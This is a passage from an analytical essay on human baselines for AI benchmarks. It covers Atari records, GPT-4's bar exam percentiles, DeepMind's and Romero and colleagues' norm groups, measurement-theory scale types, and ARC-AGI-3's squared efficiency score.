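Rainbow had almost nothing left to gain in Pong and was only about halfway to a perfect score in Breakout. Yet Breakout looks like its far stronger game when the tester is the reference, with a score of 1,444% against 118% in Pong, because the tester was much closer to perfect at Pong. As with ratio IQ, a given percentage means something different in each game, because the distance between a novice and an excellent player differs.

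The choice of baseline can also change how agents rank when their scores are combined across games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* extended the records to all 57 standard games and compared two later agents, MuZero and GDI-H3. MuZero's median score was much higher than GDI-H3's when measured against the tester, but lower when measured against the records. One of GDI-H3's creators wrote the review, so he had an interest in using the records, but anyone can check the reversal from the published scores.

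Nobody knows how many people have seriously attempted each world record, so a record in a popular game may be a much more extreme result than one in an obscure game. Record holders often played for hours, while researchers usually stopped an agent after 30 minutes and the tester's episodes lasted five minutes or less. In an easy game where the score grows with playing time, an agent could collect six times as many points as the tester just by playing longer.

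Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much the time limit affected the comparison with records. They retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which included repeating some of the agent's actions at random so that it couldn't memorise a sequence of moves. Its median was 2.61% of the record level with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit, so the limit explains very little of the gap between Rainbow and the record holders.

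Practice is harder to equalise. Rainbow trained on 200 million frames, equivalent to about 38 days of non-stop play, while the tester had two hours of practice. The 200% figure therefore means that Rainbow typically outscored a person who had practised far less. That was an achievement for a program that learned from the screen image, but it was weak evidence that Rainbow played better than people can.

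### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), asked which test-takers these were. The 90th percentile matched figures for people who sat the exam in February. Many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below the usual level. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups of candidates:

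| Norm group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | |
| July candidates | just under 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

A score's percentile in a mixed group is the average of its percentiles in each subgroup, weighted by subgroup size, so the share of repeat candidates strongly affects it. Suppose a score beats 60% of first-time candidates and 95% of repeaters. It is at the 67th percentile if 80% of the candidates in a sitting are first-timers, but at the 86th if only 25% are.

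The drop in the last row of the table also has a simple explanation. Let $P$ be the share of all candidates who scored lower and $f$ the share who failed. A passing score then beats this share of those who passed:

$$\frac{P - f}{1 - f}$$

If 27% of first-time candidates fail, a score at the 62nd percentile of all first-time candidates is at the 48th percentile of those who pass, as Martínez found. The same calculation applies when ARC Prize leaves out players who didn't finish. Only two people finished bp35, so an agent that finishes more slowly than both has outperformed 86% of the players but 0% of the finishers.

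OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam did not depend on the choice of population. Each state has a fixed pass mark, and GPT-4's reported score of 298 was above the mark in every state that used this version of the exam. Martínez also objected to the score itself. He reproduced GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the essays had been graded. If the essay marks were too generous, all four percentiles are too high.

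GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example is still useful because the same raw score produced both percentiles. The 90th percentile was relevant to almost nobody's question. Readers who wanted to know whether the model could qualify as a lawyer needed the pass mark, and those comparing it with people who had qualified needed the 48th percentile.

### Adults with a secondary education

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI systems with a distribution of people instead of a single reference human. The proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, researchers would test an AI system on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The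 ten percentiles together form the system's profile.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want to sample widely to capture the range of human ability, but they also want to know how AI systems will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. The participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

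This design is much more careful than testing whoever is available, but an evaluator who adopts it still has to decide which countries' adults the sample should represent. The schooling requirement also excludes many more adults in places where most people don't finish school than in places where nearly everyone does.

The proposal includes profiles of three imaginary systems but no test results. One system has serious weaknesses, one is above the human median on all ten faculties, and one is above every person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues set the 99th percentile on every faculty as a demanding milestone. They prefer it to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

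Estimating the 99th percentile of human performance requires a large sample. Among 100 randomly chosen people, there is a 37% chance that none are in the top 1% of the population. With 500 people, the chance falls below 1%. ARC-AGI-3 had about ten testers per game, which is far too few for such an estimate.

A system above the median on each of the ten faculties may match far fewer than half the people in the sample on all ten together. According to the proposal, such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty alone, but it would be true of all ten together only if the same people were in the bottom half every time. If the faculties were completely unrelated, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only one person in 1,024 on every faculty. Human abilities are positively related, so the real figure would lie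 between 0.1% and 50%. The problem is milder at the 99th percentile, though between 1% and 10% of people would still beat the system on at least one faculty.

Most people are good at some things and bad at others, so a system at the human median in every area can have a profile that very few people have. The composite players of ARC-AGI-3 also have profiles that very few people have.

### Everyone alive

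Romero and colleagues, who list the faults of existing baselines, propose using the world population as the norm group. No one can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, so they use language models to estimate how such a sample would do.

Their starting point is a criterion-referenced system called ADeLe, which describes what a test question demands of whoever answers it. A language model reads the question and, following written rubrics, rates it on 18 dimensions such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from level 0 to level 5 and above. These ratings say nothing yet about how many people could answer. Romero and colleagues add that by tying each level to the share $p$ of the world population who would succeed:

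$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that 10% of humanity can answer is at level 1, and a question that 1% can answer is at level 2. (The claim that such levels form a ratio scale, like length, is a separate matter.)

The human data come from five sources that publish success rates for individual questions. They include the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a timed reasoning test taken by more than 168,000 middle-aged and older Britons, and the open reasoning test ICAR. None of these samples is representative of the world's population. The original ICAR sample had nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but their average age was 26 and about three quarters lived in the United States.

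Romero and colleagues used language models to extrapolate from the people tested to the world population. They gave each model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people tested and their success rate. One question was a PISA problem about walking speed that 19% of 15-year-olds solved. The model then estimated what percentage of all living humans would solve it, taking account of factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. They used five models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

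They couldn't check the estimates for the world, because nobody knows the right answers. Instead they checked a smaller step. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. The table compares the models' average errors with the error from assuming that the whole group does exactly as well as the subgroup:

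| Test | Average error of the five models | Error when the subgroup's rate is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 percentage points | 7 points |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |

On ICAR the models removed around half of the error, which is a good result. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than leaving the number alone, and the other two were only slightly better. The models also put the TIMSS questions in a worse order of difficulty. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.71 with the true rates, against 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. (On PISA the models' errors were 9 to 11 points.)

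Even the ICAR result comes from a fairly easy test, because each subgroup is part of the whole sample it is used to predict. Two thirds of the original ICAR sample were women. In a sample like that, the women's success rate carries two thirds of the weight in the overall rate, and only the rest has to be estimated. Predicting the success rate of all humanity from that of young Americans is a much larger extrapolation.

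Romero and colleagues found that the accuracy of the TIMSS estimates differed between clusters of countries. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02, no better than guessing, in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training data and see it as evidence that the method fails predictably. That may be right, but they proposed the explanation after a computer had formed the clusters from the results, and Finland is an odd example of cultural distance from England. Either way, most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method worked best.

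The models' estimates for humanity also differ from one another. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the sample's actual success rates by 17 points on average and Grok 3's by 34, so the two sets of estimates must be at least about 17 points apart on average. The check with subgroups doesn't show which model is more accurate, since both had errors of around 4 points there.

The method did suggest that ADeLe levels are not comparable across dimensions. If they were, moving up one level would make success rarer by the same factor in every dimension. In the fitted data, the factor was about 32 for volume (which reflects how long a task takes), 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Level 4 in one dimension is therefore a far rarer ability than level 4 in another, just as an IQ of 125 was rarer at six than at twelve. The individual factors are rough. Social cognition even had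 a negative slope, meaning that questions rated as harder came out as easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples.

Even if the estimates became accurate, the world population would be an unusual standard for "human level", because it includes infants and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the standard easier for an AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated people. They see the population mainly as a way to fix the units, much as the average human foot could define a unit of length. Particular groups, such as engineers or 15-year-olds, would have their own positions on the scale, so an evaluator could compare an AI with any of them. Scoring above the world average would be a low bar for most jobs.

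### Working experts

For questions about jobs, the natural baseline is the people who do them. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their real work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering design, and completed them themselves. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's without knowing which was which. Graders rated the work of the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of cases.

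Whether a figure near 50% means parity with the typical expert depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If two equally good experts competed and graders called 10% of the pairs a tie, each expert would win 45% of the time and win or tie 55% of the time. When ties count as wins, parity is therefore above 50%, and it rises with the share of ties.

The norm group is also narrower than "American workers". A professional with 14 years of experience is probably better than a new recruit, so a model could lose most GDPval comparisons and still match the junior staff a firm would otherwise assign to the task. GDPval complements DeepMind's proposal, in which Burnell and colleagues recommend testing actual work to make decisions about deployment and testing separate faculties to explain why a system fails.

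### Which question each population answers

An evaluator can work backwards from the question to the people:

| Question | Norm group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent pick up a new game as efficiently as a newcomer? | First-time players | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Does it play better than someone with a little practice? | A tester with two hours per game | Usual Atari baseline |
| Does it play better than anyone has so far? | Record holders | Atari world records |
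| Where would it place among people entering a profession? | First-time exam candidates | Martínez's re-estimate |
| Is its work as good as an experienced professional's? | Experts in the occupation | GDPval |
| Does it have the abilities of an educated adult? | Adults who finished secondary school | DeepMind's proposal |
| How rare is its ability among humans? | The world population | Romero and colleagues |

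Some conclusions carry over from one group to another. Suppose that whatever score you pick, a larger share of experts than of beginners exceeds it. An agent's percentile among experts then can't be higher than its percentile among beginners, so an agent that beats the median expert must also beat the median beginner. The choice of group affects whether an agent beats the median only if the agent scores between the two medians. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored above the median first-time candidate and slightly below the median candidate who passed.

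The argument works only if one group is stronger than the other on the task. Adults know more than teenagers about most things, but many have forgotten the mathematics that 15-year-olds are learning for a school test, so teenagers may well be the "expert" group on a PISA question.

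## What a ratio to human performance can mean

Suppose the reference human completes a level of ARC-AGI-3 in 10 actions and an agent needs 100. The efficiency ratio is 10%, and RHAE squares it to give a level score of 1%. A reader might sum up the result in any of these ways:

- The agent used ten times as many actions as the human.
- The agent is 10% as capable as the human.
- The agent is 1% as capable as the human.

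Only the statement about actions follows from the data. The two statements about capability contradict each other, even though they come from the same playthrough, and watching the agent play more levels would not show which is right. Measurement theory, which studies what people can conclude from the numbers they assign to things, explains why.

### From rods to scale types

In the 1930s, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. The physicist Norman Campbell, one of the sceptics, argued that measurement requires a physical way of adding things together. Laying two rods end to end adds their lengths, and putting two weights on the same pan adds their weights, but no physical operation adds two sensations of loudness.

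S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, had helped create the loudness scale that the committee was arguing about. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different types of scale.

*Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, describes the mathematical theory that developed after this dispute. The theory keeps Campbell's requirement of empirical evidence but drops his requirement of physical addition. It addresses whether numbers can represent the observed facts and, if so, how much freedom remains in choosing them. Its main reference work is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, which Luce and Suppes wrote with David Krantz and Amos Tversky.

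Take the lengths of rods. The numbers $f$ must put the rods in the right order, and they must add up when someone lays rod $a$ and rod $b$ end to end (written $a \circ b$):

$$f(a) \ge f(b) \iff a \text{ is at least as long as } b$$

$$f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b)$$

A *representation theorem* shows that such numbers exist if the rods satisfy certain rules, for example that two rods laid end to end have the same total length in either order. A *uniqueness theorem* shows that any two suitable sets of numbers differ only by a constant factor, as lengths in metres and feet do. Squaring the numbers would ruin the representation, because rods of 3 and 4 metres make a length of 7 metres, but the squares 9 and 16 don't add up to 49.

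An admissible transformation is a change of numbers that keeps everything the measurement represents. For length, multiplying by a positive constant is admissible and squaring is not. Other types of scale allow more freedom, or less:

| Scale | Admissible transformations of $x$ | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Finishing places in a race |
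| Interval | $ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Log-interval | $ax^p$, with $a, p > 0$ | The "size" of a pizza, as a diameter or an area |
| Ratio | $ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length in metres or feet |
| Absolute | None, apart from leaving $x$ alone | The number of eggs in a box |

The log-interval scale is the least familiar. Pizza size is an example. A pizza with twice the diameter of another has four times the area, so "twice as big" is ambiguous. But diameter and area put pizzas in the same order, and by either measure the ratio of a 40 cm pizza to a 20 cm one equals the ratio of a 30 cm pizza to a 15 cm one. Taking logarithms turns a log-interval scale into an interval scale, hence the name.

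Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale, whereas Luce and Suppes class it as absolute. Ratios are safe on both.

### Which statements are meaningful

*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* (Fisher, 2004) quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts, who calls a statement meaningful if its truth value stays the same under any admissible transformation of every scale in it. This test goes back to work by Suppes in the 1950s.

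A statement is "meaningful", in the technical sense used here, if changing the units can't change whether it is true. Roberts (2009) gives the example "This talk will be three times as long as the next talk." The ratio is the same in minutes and in seconds, so the sentence is meaningful even if it turns out to be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of a weather presenter who says that today's 40°F is twice as warm as yesterday's 20°F. That is meaningless, because the same temperatures are about 4 and −7 in Celsius.

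Averages can fail the test too. Fisher repeats Roberts's example of two groups of three people rated on a five-point scale. The first group scores 4, 4 and 4, and the second scores 5, 4 and 1, so the first has the higher mean (4 against 3.33). If the scale is only ordinal, an evaluator may replace the ratings 1 to 5 with 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keep the same order. The means become 100 and 101, so the second group now has the higher mean. The two medians stay equal under any replacement that keeps the order, because both are the rating 4.

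### Actions and capability

"The agent used ten times as many actions as the human" is a meaningful statement because the ratio doesn't depend on the unit. If evaluators recorded actions by the dozen, it would still be ten. The ratio does depend on what counts as an action (ARC-AGI-3, for instance, does not count reasoning), but an evaluator who changes that definition is measuring something else.

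"The agent is 10% as capable as the human" is a claim about whatever produces the agent's play and would also affect its performance in other games. The claim is meaningful only if capability has a ratio scale, with a true zero and a way to tell when one agent has twice as much capability as another, and nobody has established such a scale. If fewer actions indicate greater capability, action counts can rank agents by capability, but they don't measure how far apart the agents are.

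Luce and Suppes make a similar point about ability tests. Test makers count correct answers and norm the totals on a group of people, but they have not provided axioms, the conditions under which the totals would represent an amount of ability. Stevens was also cautious. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, with a question mark, as interval.

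Confusing a measured result with the ability behind it can reverse a conclusion. Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* illustrates this with an imaginary memory experiment, based on an argument by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Two groups memorise letters and try to recall them after a short delay and a longer one. Group A's recall rate falls by about 25 percentage points and group B's by about 8, so group A seems to forget faster. But suppose recall rises with memory strength along a curve that flattens near the top. Group B starts higher on the curve, where a large loss of strength reduces recall only slightly. On the curve used in the example, group B loses more memory strength than group A, 0.3 compared with 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

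The claim that "the agent is 1% as capable" has the same problem, and it also contradicts the 10% figure. Suppose capability had a ratio scale on which the human scored 1 and the agent 0.1. Changing the unit would multiply both scores by the same constant, so the agent would still have a tenth of the human's capability, not a hundredth. A reader therefore can't treat both the efficiency ratio and its square as amounts of capability on the same scale.

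People who disagree about whether one pizza is "twice as big" as another can settle it by specifying diameter or area, since each has its own measurement procedure. A claim that an AI agent is "twice as capable" as a human can't be settled this way, because there is no such procedure for capability.

### Why the exponent is a convention

More of the capability claims would be meaningful if we also assumed that equal ratios of efficiency are equal steps in capability, so that going from 40 actions to 20 on a level is as big an improvement as going from 20 to 10. That is a lot to assume, since the last few wasted actions might be much harder to eliminate than the first. If the assumption holds, and the numbers represent only the order of the agents and the equality of these steps, efficiency measures capability on a log-interval scale.

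An evaluator could then raise the efficiency ratio $e$ to any positive power $p$, because the same steps would still be equal:

$$\frac{e_1^p}{e_2^p} = \frac{e_3^p}{e_4^p} \iff \frac{e_1}{e_2} = \frac{e_3}{e_4}$$

Setting the reference human to 100% removes the freedom to multiply by a constant, but the exponent remains open:

| Efficiency ratio | Square root ($p = 0.5$) | Unchanged ($p = 1$) | Squared ($p = 2$) | Cubed ($p = 3$) |
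|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Under this assumption, the four score columns represent the same facts about capability. The agent in the bottom row is 32%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% as capable as a human, depending on which exponent the evaluator picked. According to Stevens's article, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values is "not even an interval scale".

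Comparisons between gains in percentage points also become meaningless. Suppose one model's efficiency ratio rises from 10% to 30%, and another's from 60% to 75%. The first model gains more points (20 against 15), but after squaring, it gains 8 and the second gains about 20. With every exponent, though, the first model improves by a larger factor. The factors are 3 and 1.25 before squaring, and 9 and about 1.56 after.

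Physicists face a similar choice with mass, which depends on an object's volume and material. Someone who knew only which objects were heavier could represent that order by volume times density, or equally well by volume squared times density squared. Luce and Suppes explain how a further empirical law links this representation to ordinary volume, which adds up when someone combines two pieces of material. Physicists can then choose the exponent 1 so that the two agree. Evaluators know of no way to combine two agents' capabilities that would give them a similar reason to prefer one exponent.

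A narrower question may allow only one exponent. If every action costs a dollar, the agent in the example costs ten times as much as the human, and only the unsquared ratio correctly compares their costs.

### A proposed ratio scale

Romero and colleagues describe their scales of ability as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. They used language models to estimate what share $p$ of the world's population could answer a question, and set the question's level at $-\log_B p$.

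This definition works as a measure of rarity. Changing the base $B$ only multiplies every level by a constant, and the scale has a natural zero at questions everyone can answer. Levels can also be added, like the lengths of rods laid end to end, if success on one question is independent of success on another. The share of people who can answer both is then the product of the two shares, so the levels add up. For example, answering one level-4 question is as rare as answering two independent level-2 questions.

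But Romero and colleagues also use a second formula, from the original version of their rating system:

$$L = \log_B\left(\frac{\sqrt{B}}{p}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \log_B p$$

It puts every question half a level higher. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1 or 1.5, and a question that 1% can answer is at level 2 or 2.5. The harder question's level is twice the easier one's under one formula and 1.67 times under the other. Stevens's article is strict about this: if someone can choose a new zero point, the scale is not a ratio scale. Romero and colleagues could solve the problem by using only $-\log_B p$. (The extra half-level doesn't affect their estimates of the base in each dimension, because those depend only on slopes.)

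The description of the rating system contains another inconsistency. According to it, the system is designed so that doubling a question's demand halves the log-odds of success. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Using natural logarithms, a 10% chance of success has log-odds of about −2.2, and halving that gives −1.1, or a 25% chance. Doubling the demand of a hard question would therefore make success more likely. This is probably a slip in the wording, but it leaves unclear what "twice the demand" means.

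Even with a fixed formula, a score that measures rarity on a ratio scale does not measure ability on one. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in 100 is taller than 191 cm, and one in 10,000 is taller than 201 cm. These heights are at rarity levels 2 and 4, but a man of 201 cm is only about 5% taller than one of 191 cm. Similarly, far fewer people can match an AI at level 4 than an AI at level 2, but this does not show that the first AI is twice as capable.

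### Can anyone build a scale of ability?

Even an interval scale of ability would be useful, because evaluators could compare the gap between two agents with the gap between two others. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to establish interval scales without physical addition, using a method called *additive conjoint measurement*. It applies when an outcome depends on two factors, such as which agent plays and which level it faces. The method needs only comparisons between outcomes, but these must satisfy conditions that Luce and Suppes set out.

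One condition is that the agents must rank in the same order on every level, and the levels must rank in the same order for every agent. If agent A beats agent B on one level and loses to it on another, the condition fails. Another, the Thomsen condition, concerns ties. If agent A does as well on level Z as agent C does on level Y, and C does as well on level X as B does on Z, then A must do as well on X as B does on Y.

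Together with two more technical conditions, this guarantees that each agent and each level can be given a number so that the sums put all the outcomes in the right order. Both sets of numbers form interval scales with a common unit, so an evaluator could find that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C.

Luce and Suppes note that taking exponentials turns the sums into products and the interval scales into log-interval scales. Both versions fit the same comparisons, so even if this method succeeded completely, it would not establish ratios between agents or show that an agent is 10% as capable as a person.

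In practice, test designers more often use a *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It assumes that a person's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$ determine the chance $P$ of a correct answer:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and agent B has a 50% chance. A's odds are then 4 and B's are 1. On a harder question where B's chance is 20% (odds of 0.25), the model predicts that A's odds are again four times B's, which gives A odds of 1, or a 50% chance. Evaluators can check such predictions against real results. METR fits a curve of the same shape to agents' successes and failures, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task in place of difficulty.

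Fisher, who advocates Rasch models, argues that their log-odds units provide a ratio scale, in the sense that any difference can serve as a unit for measuring the others. Differences in temperature also have this property, yet 40°F is not twice as warm as 20°F. If the model holds, an evaluator can say that A's odds of success are four times B's on every question. Calling A four times as able again depends on the choice of exponent, since someone who defined ability as the square root of the odds would call A twice as able.

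The psychologist Joel Michell's more basic objection is that researchers assume psychological attributes are quantities and measure them without first testing that assumption. Luce and Suppes mention his criticism of Stevens, who in later experiments told people to match the ratio between two sensations and classed the results as a ratio scale. Michell regards this as little more than a play on the word "ratio".

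Conjoint measurement partly answers Michell's objection, because real data can violate its conditions, and data from AI agents could well do so. If one agent is better at remembering rules and another at finding its way around, their ranking may differ between levels, and then no single number for each agent can represent the results. Romero and colleagues avoid assuming a single ability by using 18 dimensions, but each dimension would need its own evidence.

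A Rasch model that fits the data is weaker evidence that an attribute is a quantity. Fisher accepts that some attributes may not be quantifiable, and argues that checks of the model's fit can reveal this. These checks can catch some failures, such as agents whose ranking changes from question to question. But the model estimates the distances between agents partly from how inconsistent their results are. If each agent solved every question up to a certain difficulty and none above it, the results would show which agents were ahead and which questions separated them, but the model could not estimate the size of the gaps. The distances therefore depend partly on the model's assumption about how chance affects the answers.

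### The case against policing statistics

Many statisticians reject the idea that scale types should decide which calculations people may do. Their favourite example comes from Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to student football teams from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor consults a statistician, who promptly averages them. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the 1,600 that the team bought have a mean of 50.3. The statistician compares the difference with what chance would produce:

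$$\frac{54.3 - 50.3}{16 / \sqrt{1600}} = 10$$

A random sample would be this far out less than 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of the numbers, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels and can't be added or multiplied. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

Lord's real concern was exam marks. The year before, in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) had complained of a popular "libel" on test scores and on statistical work with them.

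Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that Lord's story doesn't refute Stevens. The numbers are only labels when they identify players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. They argue that the mean measures the machine's bias on an interval scale, so averaging is legitimate even by Stevens's rules.

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues instead that a number's scale type depends on the question it is used to answer. In its example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked whether the number matched hers, using it as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that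 he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that researchers have often learned something useful from calculations that Stevens's rules forbid. Stevens himself admitted this about averaging ordinal data. They think analysts should explore their data freely and then check whether the data can plausibly provide the type of scale a conclusion requires.

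This more lenient way of using scale types seems better, and it still doesn't support calling the agent that needed 100 actions "10% as capable." The number 100 is a count of the agent's actions, but as a measure of capability it is at best a rank. "10% as capable" needs a ratio scale, which the data can't plausibly provide.

Mayo-Wilson reaches a similar position by separating statistical conclusions from research conclusions. An evaluator can average RHAE scores and test whether two models differ on the benchmark without any theory of measurement. The evaluator does need such a theory to claim that one model exceeds the other by a certain amount in some underlying ability.

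### Scores as indexes and statements of value

A score can be useful without measuring a quantity. Decathlon points, for example, are an index that combines running times with throwing distances, using a formula that reflects a decision about how much each performance should be worth. A decathlete with 10% more points therefore doesn't have 10% more athletic ability.

An evaluator can defend squaring on the same grounds. If wasted actions matter a great deal, an agent that uses twice as many actions as the human can reasonably lose 75% of the credit. The exponent is then a value judgement, and critics can ask whether it rewards the right behaviour. A level score of 1% means that the agent earned 1% of the credit it would have received for matching the human.

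Evidence that an index predicts other results can also support its use. Mayo-Wilson notes that recall rates would be interesting in themselves if they predicted performance on other memory tasks. Similarly, if average RHAE scores predicted how well agents cope with unfamiliar software, and did so better than average efficiency ratios, evaluators would have a practical reason to prefer the squared score. They still couldn't say that an agent with a score of 1% has a hundredth of a person's ability.

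## Squaring, capping and taking logarithms

After choosing a reference human, an evaluator has to turn the efficiency ratio into a score. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio and caps the result. Other evaluators use the ratio unchanged, take its logarithm, or record only whether the agent beat the human. The choice of formula changes how far apart agents appear. On a single level, it cannot rank a less efficient agent above a more efficient one, although caps and thresholds can produce ties.

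### Four scores for the same play

Here are four formulas applied to the same five efficiency ratios, without any cap:

| Efficiency ratio | Linear | Squared | Logarithmic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | −3.32 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | −1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | −0.15 | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 200% | 400% | +1 | 100% |

The logarithmic score uses base 2, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets −1, and one that needs half as many gets +1. The threshold score gives full marks to any agent that matches or beats the human and zero to the rest.

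The slope of each formula is the rate at which the score rises with the efficiency ratio $e$, and it shows where the formula separates agents. The slope is 1 for the linear score, $2e$ for the squared score and $1/(e \ln 2)$ for the logarithmic score.

| Efficiency ratio | Linear slope | Squared slope | Logarithmic slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
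| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 |

The logarithmic slopes are in doublings, so they can't be compared directly with the other two columns. The threshold score has a slope of zero everywhere except at parity, where it jumps from zero to the maximum.

Squaring therefore spreads out agents near parity and crowds weak agents together near zero. The gap between two agents follows from a bit of school algebra:

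$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 + e_2)$$

The squared gap is the linear gap multiplied by the sum of the two ratios, so squaring widens the gap whenever the ratios add up to more than 1. Suppose the human needs 100 actions:

| Actions of the two agents | Linear gap | Squared gap | Logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 125 | 11 points | 19 points | 0.18 doublings |
| 500 and 1,000 | 10 points | 3 points | 1 doubling |

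On the linear score, the gap between the two efficient agents is about the same as the gap between the two wasteful ones. On the squared score, the gap between the efficient agents is much larger, and on the logarithmic score, the gap between the wasteful agents is much larger.

A logarithmic score would suit a benchmark in which agents range from very poor to far better than people, but an agent that never finishes a level has a ratio of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The evaluator therefore has to choose a floor. *VISTA* says the AI GameStore benchmark sets the human median in each game to 100, raises any score below 1 to 1, and takes the geometric mean over ten games, which is equivalent to averaging logarithms. An agent that equals the human median in nine games and scores zero in the tenth gets 63. With a floor of 0.1, the same agent would get 50.

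Threshold results don't depend on the exponent, because a ratio above 1 is still above 1 after squaring. ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the reference human on 96% of levels would therefore hold under any of the formulas above, but it does depend on the choice of reference human. It also doesn't show how many fewer actions the model used, so ARC Prize adds that it used 51.7% fewer per level on average.

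### Why ARC Prize squares the ratio

ARC Prize (2026) added squaring to the benchmark's software late, on 9 March 2026, the month of the launch. The same release gave later levels extra weight. According to the release notes, a score of 0.5 "now becomes 0.25".

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a linear formula would be too generous, because an agent that used twice as many actions as the human would still get half the credit. It says squaring makes it easier to tell near-human play from much worse play. The foundation also wants to discourage brute force, in which an agent tries one thing after another until something works.

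The slopes support this argument only for agents with ratios above 0.5. Squaring makes differences harder to see among agents that need more than twice as many actions as the human. That may be acceptable if the benchmark is meant to show when AI reaches human efficiency, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to follow progress among weak agents.

Squaring also makes scores more sensitive to the baseline, because a small percentage error in the human action count becomes roughly twice as large in the score. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the baselines of the 15 public games that ARC Prize republished in April 2026, when it also switched to the median finisher. The total rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, or 11.3%. If every level's baseline rose by that much, an agent that played as before and stayed below the cap would score 11.3% higher under a linear formula and 24% higher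 under a squared one.

Another objection is that the standard prompt tells agents to win but doesn't mention efficiency, yet an agent that needs 13 actions where the human needed 10 gets only 59% for the level. According to ARC Prize, people got the same prompt, and the foundation paid them a bonus for finishing a game, not for finishing it quickly. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures how efficiently agents play when nobody has asked them to be efficient. *VISTA*, by contrast, uses a prompt that tells the model to finish "with as few game actions as possible".

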